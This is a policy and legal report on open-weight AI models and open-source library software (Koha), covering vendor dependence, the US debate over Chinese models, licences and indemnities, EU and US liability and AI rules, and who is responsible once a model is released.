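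Both companies give away good models and keep their best ones. This suits deployers, but it will last only as long as it fits each company's business plans. Patience notes that Meta makes no money directly from Muse Spark Open, so a new strategy could end the series. If every developer stopped publishing weights today, existing copies would keep working, but a four-month lag behind the best closed models would grow to 16 months within a year. As the lag grew, a deployer's threat to leave its closed vendor would weaken.

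### The American debate over Chinese models

Governments can also limit which open-weight models a deployer may use. Whether to do so became an urgent question in the United States after Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Most of the leading open-weight models were Chinese, so a ban on them would have removed much of the competition that restrains American vendors' prices.

US officials had considered restrictions before. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four ideas from 2025:

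- The Commerce Department could have added Chinese AI developers to its Entity List, which would in effect have required American companies to get a licence to use their models.
- Security agencies could have published a warning to discourage their use.
- An executive order could have made American hosts of Chinese models guarantee their security and accept liability for breaches.
- The Commerce Department could have used its powers over domestic supply chains.

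Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all four, but by July 2026 some of those officials had left the government and support for a ban was growing.

There were real security arguments for restrictions. Just Security, a website on law and national security, cites research by the security company CrowdStrike, which found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a request mentioned topics the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. The White House also accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable through distillation.

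On 24 July a group of technology companies published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), that urged policymakers to avoid premature restrictions. The signatories argued that open weights create competition among cloud companies and chipmakers as well as model developers, and that customers can be sure they will not become "locked into a single provider". They acknowledged that modified copies of published weights are "difficult to trace or reverse", but thought relying on a few closed models was also dangerous.

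More than 200 companies and organisations signed within a week. Many had a commercial interest in the outcome. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, Amazon and Microsoft rent out computers, and Together AI and Fireworks AI host open-weight models. Google and OpenAI signed after first abstaining, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic did not sign, and critics accused it of using safety as an excuse to protect its business.

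Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a statement that Anthropic published. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and agreed that they give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would do little about misuse, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. But he disputed the letter's claims about safety. He thought it at least as likely that wide access would help attackers more than defenders, especially in biology, where someone might make a weapon much faster than others could produce a defence.

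Amodei asked for three other measures: tighter controls on selling chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises New York Times reporting, states that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. This does not necessarily contradict Amodei, because a company can support controls on chips and distillation without wanting to ban open weights. But those controls could also reduce the number of good open-weight models available to Anthropic's customers.

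The administration backed away from a ban after the industry protested. In August, Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the government's new framework for advanced models explicitly did not restrict open models after release. Limits on access to Chinese models and on government purchases were still under negotiation. In mid-October, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List over distillation. American companies could therefore still use the models, though those that sell to the government would be wise to have an alternative.

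### The chips and the hosts

Two other developments have kept pressure on the supply of open weights. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Anthropic has also made its models harder to distil. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* calls both developments serious threats to Chinese developers. It is too early to know whether those developers will release fewer or weaker models. If they do, American deployers could lose some of their leverage even without a law against using open weights.

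Deployers also need to own or rent chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, is in an unusually strong position because it also bought Hugging Face. In August the payments company Stripe bought OpenRouter for a reported $7.5 billion, Gillin notes. Neither purchase stops a deployer from getting weights elsewhere or contacting a host directly. But a company that leaves a closed vendor to avoid dependence may end up relying on Nvidia for both the model file and the chips that run it.

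Hosts can have financial trouble too. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs on a large scale, has borrowed heavily, and in October 2026 the yields on some of its bonds rose above 15%, a sign that investors saw a substantial risk of default. Patience doubts that the company is in real danger. If a large host did fail, its customers could take their models elsewhere, but they would all be looking for available GPUs at once.

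More competition among chipmakers would help deployers. Microsoft plans to introduce its Maia 300 chip in 2027 and claims it will produce 40% more tokens than leading GPU systems for the same electricity. The chip would make Microsoft less dependent on Nvidia, but most deployers would probably have to rent it from Microsoft.

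## Who is legally responsible when no vendor runs the software?

An organisation that runs open software itself usually has nobody to sue when the software fails. The licence excludes the developers' liability, and European Union (EU) product law largely exempts software that people give away. Responsibility then falls on the organisation, or on a company that has built a product on the software. These rules are harder to apply to open-weight models than to Koha, because many developers of open-weight models are large businesses.

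### What licences and contracts promise

Koha's licence, the GPL, excludes every warranty it legally can. The user bears "the entire risk as to the quality and performance of the program" and pays for any repairs. If an attacker had used bug 41593 to steal patron records, the library could not have expected Koha's developers to cover the cost.

Proprietary licences usually contain similar exclusions, so a library that switches loses less legal protection than it might expect. A proprietary vendor usually signs a contract to fix faults and keep a hosted service running, but a Koha library can buy the same promises from a support company. The GPL expressly allows companies to charge for warranty protection.

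Such contracts may not cover the full loss, because software suppliers commonly cap their liability at about one year's fees. Suppose a library pays $8,000 a year for hosted Koha, and a break-in that the host should have prevented costs the library $150,000. With that cap, the library would recover at most $8,000. A large consortium might negotiate a higher cap or insist that the host carry insurance.

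OpenAI published gpt-oss under the Apache License 2.0, an open-source licence that disclaims warranties much as the GPL does. The licence also grants perpetual and irrevocable copyright permission, so OpenAI cannot withdraw it from a deployer that follows the terms.

Other open-weight licences are less standard. Cooley warns that some restrict commercial use or volume, and that some forbid using the model to develop a competing one. Meta's Llama licences, for example, required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission. Few deployers are that large, but a lawyer still has to read each custom licence, and a company that fine-tunes a model and passes it on may take on extra obligations.

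The biggest contractual difference between open and closed models is the indemnity, a promise to pay someone else's legal costs and damages. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic announced copyright indemnities for business customers in 2023. If an author sues a customer because a model reproduced part of a book, the vendor defends the case and pays any damages, subject to conditions. Microsoft and OpenAI, for instance, excluded customers who had switched off the relevant filters.

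A company that downloads gpt-oss gets no such promise from OpenAI. Cooley adds that a self-hosting company may lack contractual protection against harmful, inaccurate or discriminatory replies, and recommends human review and technical checks to compensate.

A deployer can buy some of this protection back. Companies that host models may offer contractual protections and established security controls, according to Cooley. But a host that promises to keep its servers secure may not be promising anything about the text someone else used to train the model. Red Hat went further in 2024, announcing that subscribers to its AI version of Linux would get an indemnity for IBM's open-weight Granite models. It could offer this partly because IBM, its parent company, had trained them. A host that offered the same indemnity for Kimi or DeepSeek would be covering a model whose training it had not seen.

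### Which European rules apply in December 2026?

No private licence can cancel the duties that a government imposes. The EU has three main laws on the subject, and they take effect at different times:

| Rules | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act: reporting attacks | Manufacturers have had to report since 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: other duties of manufacturers, and all duties of open-source stewards | Start on 11 December 2027 |
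| Product Liability Directive | Countries must adopt national laws by 9 December 2026 |
| AI Act: general-purpose models | Apply to new models since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026; older models have until August 2027 |
| AI Act: ban on systems that make sexual images of people without consent | Starts in December 2026 |
| AI Act: most high-risk uses | Start in December 2027 |

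### Does Koha have a manufacturer?

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for products that contain software. Its main duties fall on the manufacturer, the person or company that develops a product and markets it under its own name. From December 2027, manufacturers will have to assess security risks, ship products with secure default settings and deal with flaws for the product's expected period of use, normally at least five years.

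The duty to report exploited flaws already applies. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours, more details within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix. The reporting website opened the day the duty began, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026).

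Koha appears to have no manufacturer in this sense. The law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises the European Commission's guidance on the act, which treats free software as outside the market if people can get it without paying, even if they can buy support separately. However, the act's preamble lists charging for technical support, beyond recovering costs, as a possible sign of commercial activity. The guidance is not binding, so a court could take a stricter view of a company that builds its own Koha packages and charges to install them on customers' servers.

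Hosted Koha is probably outside the act as well, because the library uses the program remotely and never receives a copy. Orrick notes that such software is regularly out of scope. A separate EU security directive covers cloud companies, but generally only medium-sized or larger ones, and many European Koha companies are probably too small.

The act also creates lighter duties for an "open-source software steward", an organisation that supports the development of free software meant for commercial use and keeps the project viable. A steward must have a written security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but the authorities cannot fine it. From December 2027 it will also have to report exploited flaws, to the extent that it takes part in development.

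It is hard to say who Koha's steward would be. *Cyber Resilience Act*, a report by the German technology site Heise on a white paper about stewards, points out that a steward must be a legal entity and that most open-source projects have none behind them. The Horowhenua trust is a legal entity and holds property for the project, but its main job is running libraries. The release managers control what goes into each version, but they are individuals, often employed by different companies. If neither qualifies, nobody has a duty under the act to maintain Koha's security process.

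A European library that runs Koha on its own has no duties under the act either, because it only uses the software. This holds even if its programmers rewrite half the code, since the act does not treat software that a public body modifies purely for its own use as a product on the market. People who contribute code to a project they do not control are also exempt, so the library can send its patches to the Koha community without becoming responsible for the result.

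Whether the act applies to the company with the fine-tuned model depends on how customers reach the model. If they type questions into a website, the act probably does not apply. If the company sells a phone app whose assistant runs on its own servers, the company is a manufacturer, and the act covers the server software as well as the app because the app cannot work without it.

That company would also have to check the open-source components it uses. If it finds a flaw in vLLM, for example, it will have to tell vLLM's developers and share any fix it writes with them. The GPL has never required anything like this, so a company can fix Koha on its own server and keep the fix to itself, as LibLime did with its improvements.

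### Who pays when software injures someone?

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lets an injured person claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving carelessness. It treats software and AI systems as products, however people access them. A closed model behind an API can therefore count as a product under the directive, although the Cyber Resilience Act usually doesn't cover it.

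The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. But it works through national laws, and not every country is ready. Five days before the deadline, Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. An Austrian injured by software in January may have to rely on the old rules or sue the state for missing the deadline.

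Free software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity. When a manufacturer builds such software into a product, the manufacturer is liable for its defects and the original developers are not. This rule protects Koha's volunteers and contributors, while a company that sold a device containing Koha would be liable for defects in the whole device, including Koha.

An open-weight model's claim to the exemption is less clear. The directive describes free software as software whose source code is public, but most open-weight releases omit the training code and data. The directive also applies to free products that have a business purpose. Moonshot AI gives away weights and sells access to the same models through its API, so a claimant could argue that the free release is advertising for the paid service. No court seems to have ruled on the question.

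A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to supply a security update while the product remains within its control, which the directive treats as lasting as long as the manufacturer can still supply updates. A phone maker can plainly supply them. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version but cannot install it for anyone, and the directive's preamble does not discuss that situation. The developer would presumably argue that its control ended when it released the model. A claimant could respond that publishing a new version counts as supplying an update, regardless of who installs it.

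The position is simpler for the company that fine-tuned the model. Under the directive, someone who substantially modifies a product and puts it into service becomes its manufacturer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money they lose. If the company's chatbot encouraged a customer to self-harm, the customer's family could claim from the company even though another firm had trained the model.

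The company might reply that its chatbot only gave information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though it had printed a health tip telling readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot's bad advice is similar, but the directive expressly counts AI systems as products, and a chatbot writes each reply for one person, so the courts may well treat chatbots differently.

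The exclusion of financial loss matters a great deal for misuse. Victims of an AI-assisted romance fraud usually suffer no harm that the directive covers, so they could not use it against the developer, the host or anyone else. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to sue over an AI company's carelessness, but the Commission withdrew its proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian member of the European Parliament Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left and the case for trying again. Parliament is divided. Nobody would excuse an exploding phone charger as innovation, one Green member complains in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

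### Stolen patron records

The liability directive also excludes breaches of privacy, which are the most likely serious harm from a badly maintained library system. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, fills much of that gap and applies to a library whatever software it uses.

Under the GDPR, the library is the "controller" of its patrons' data because it decides why and how to use that data. Its security measures must be appropriate to the risk, taking cost into account, and it must normally report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours. Patrons who suffer harm can claim compensation. A small library would not need to spend as much on security as a bank, but it would have trouble justifying its use of a version of Koha that no longer received fixes.

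If the library hires a host, the host becomes a "processor" with its own security duties, and patrons can also claim compensation from it if it was at fault. The library must still choose a competent host and remains responsible to its patrons. The same rules apply to a company whose fine-tuned model handles customers' messages.

### When does fine-tuning make a company the developer?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to document their models for regulators and for companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Cooley notes that developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation but must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

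The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it from attackers. Epoch AI estimates that training gpt-oss-120b took 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations, about half the threshold. Training Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, took 3.8 × 10²⁵, so a new model trained with that much computation would not be exempt even if it were openly published.

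Some of these duties are difficult for a developer that no longer controls the model. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the act, recognises that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release. According to Özcan and colleagues, it encourages developers to focus instead on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that will use the model.

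European Commission guidelines from July 2025 set out when someone who modifies a model takes over the developer's duties. The usual test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For gpt-oss-120b, that threshold is about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations.

Suppose a company fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens, far more text than most customer-service departments would collect. The model uses about 5.1 billion of its weights for each token, and training takes roughly six operations per weight per token:

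6 × 5.1 billion × 100 million ≈ 3 × 10¹⁸ operations

That is about 500,000 times too small to make the company responsible for the model. The company still has duties as a chatbot operator, such as making sure customers know they are talking to a machine. If it used the model to sort job applications, it would face the stricter rules for high-risk uses, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists.

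A threshold based on computing makes sense for assigning paperwork, because a company that adds a little training should not have to document the whole model. It works badly for misuse, because removing a model's refusals takes very little computing. The guidelines would not treat the person who does this as the new developer, even though it may be the change that matters most for safety. The new ban on systems that make sexual images of people without consent avoids this problem by prohibiting a type of system regardless of how much training went into it, but it will be hard to enforce against an anonymous person with a private copy.

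### The United States

No federal law imposes general safety duties on developers or deployers of open-weight models. The White House has voluntary review guidelines for advanced models, but reporting cited by Cooley suggests they do not cover open-weight ones. On 30 September 2026, senators from both parties called for makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability for the models' misuse, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

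Some states have passed their own laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, applies to developers of models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish information about each new model and report critical safety incidents, and the largest must also publish a safety framework. The act does not exempt open-weight models, but gpt-oss-120b is below the threshold, since its training took only about a twentieth as many operations. New York passed a similar law that takes effect in January 2027.

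Since January 2026, Texas has prohibited both developers and deployers from developing or deploying an AI system with the intention of encouraging self-harm or crime. That prohibition doesn't cover a company that carelessly weakens its model's refusals, because the company has no such intention. Victims would have to rely on ordinary state law on negligence and defective products, and courts are still deciding how that applies to AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother's product-liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed after her son's death, but the parties later settled, which left the main questions open.

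An American library that runs Koha without a vendor is in much the same position as a European one. The GPL protects Koha's developers from liability, and state laws require the library to notify patrons if certain personal data leak.

### Should responsibility follow control?

These laws assign responsibility piecemeal. Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source website system Drupal, proposes a general principle in *Responsibility follows control*, a July 2026 essay on the blog dri.es. He argues that when AI causes harm, each person or organisation should answer for the decisions it controlled. Buytaert openly favours open weights and also co-founded Acquia, which sells services for Drupal.

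If someone uses Drupal to run a fraudulent website, that person is responsible for the fraud, not the Drupal project. But the project controls how it handles security flaws. Its security team, like Koha's, keeps a reported flaw private until a fix is ready, and the team would be to blame if it handled this process badly.

Buytaert divides responsibility for AI in the same way. He holds developers responsible for testing a model and deciding to release it. Websites such as Hugging Face are responsible for showing where a model came from and checking that its files are intact. Companies that build products are responsible for what the model can access and which actions need a person's approval, and users are responsible for deliberate misuse.

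Buytaert once wanted a regulator to approve software as the US Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. He now prefers the way governments regulate driving, because a general-purpose model has countless uses, while a drug is approved for only a few. Car manufacturers must meet safety standards, drivers need licences, and in many US states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone.

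Blocking the release of a model is a last resort in this scheme. A government should do it only with clear evidence that the answer to both of these questions is yes:

- Would the release make catastrophic harm much easier, compared with closed models and other tools that people can already use?
- Would blocking it meaningfully reduce that danger, instead of moving access to another country or website?

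Buytaert uses "catastrophic harm" to mean mass casualties or something comparable, so ordinary fraud doesn't count. As of July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had crossed this threshold, but thought one eventually would.

### When control ended at release

The principle works least well when a criminal has a private copy of a model. The criminal is responsible but may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. The developer is the only other party that ever had control, and it lost that control when it released the model. Buytaert concedes that for a sufficiently dangerous model, the release could be the last moment when anyone has meaningful control.

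The Drupal example is little help here. Most site owners want to install security fixes, so the Drupal project keeps some influence over them after release, but a gang that downloaded a model to commit crimes doesn't want a safer version. If responsibility follows control, a developer that can never correct its decision to release a model should have to take much more care before releasing it than Drupal's developers take before releasing a new version.

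The two-part test would rarely stop a release. The first question is much like the added-risk test that developers already apply and has the same weaknesses. The answer for Kimi K3.1 Pro would probably have been no, because Claude Mythos 5 was already available. A fairer version would compare the new model with what a criminal can already use without supervision.

Answering yes to the second question is even harder. A European government could not have stopped Moonshot from publishing in China, and China's government could have pointed out that an American developer might soon release something similar. Each could truthfully say that acting alone would achieve little. That is a good reason for governments to act together, but the test as written would let each do nothing.

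### When the deployer lacks the skill

A library that runs Koha on its own decides when to install a fix, but it may have nobody who understands the announcement. Under Buytaert's principle, it is still responsible. That seems harsh, but excusing the library would be worse for its patrons, who had no say. The library could have hired a host, and if it cannot afford a host or a technician, it probably should not keep sensitive records on its own server.

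The exposed Ollama servers are a different case because many of their owners may not know there is anything to control. Ollama's developers could protect every new installation by adding a login once, while each owner has to discover the danger separately. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. By that standard, much of the responsibility belongs with the developers, even though they run none of the exposed servers.

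Buytaert's principle can lead to the same result if control covers default settings. The Cyber Resilience Act may lead there too. Ollama's program is free, but the company behind it also sells a cloud service, and Orrick notes that free software can count as on the market when it helps its maker sell something else. If regulators take that view of Ollama, the company will have to make new versions secure by default from December 2027.
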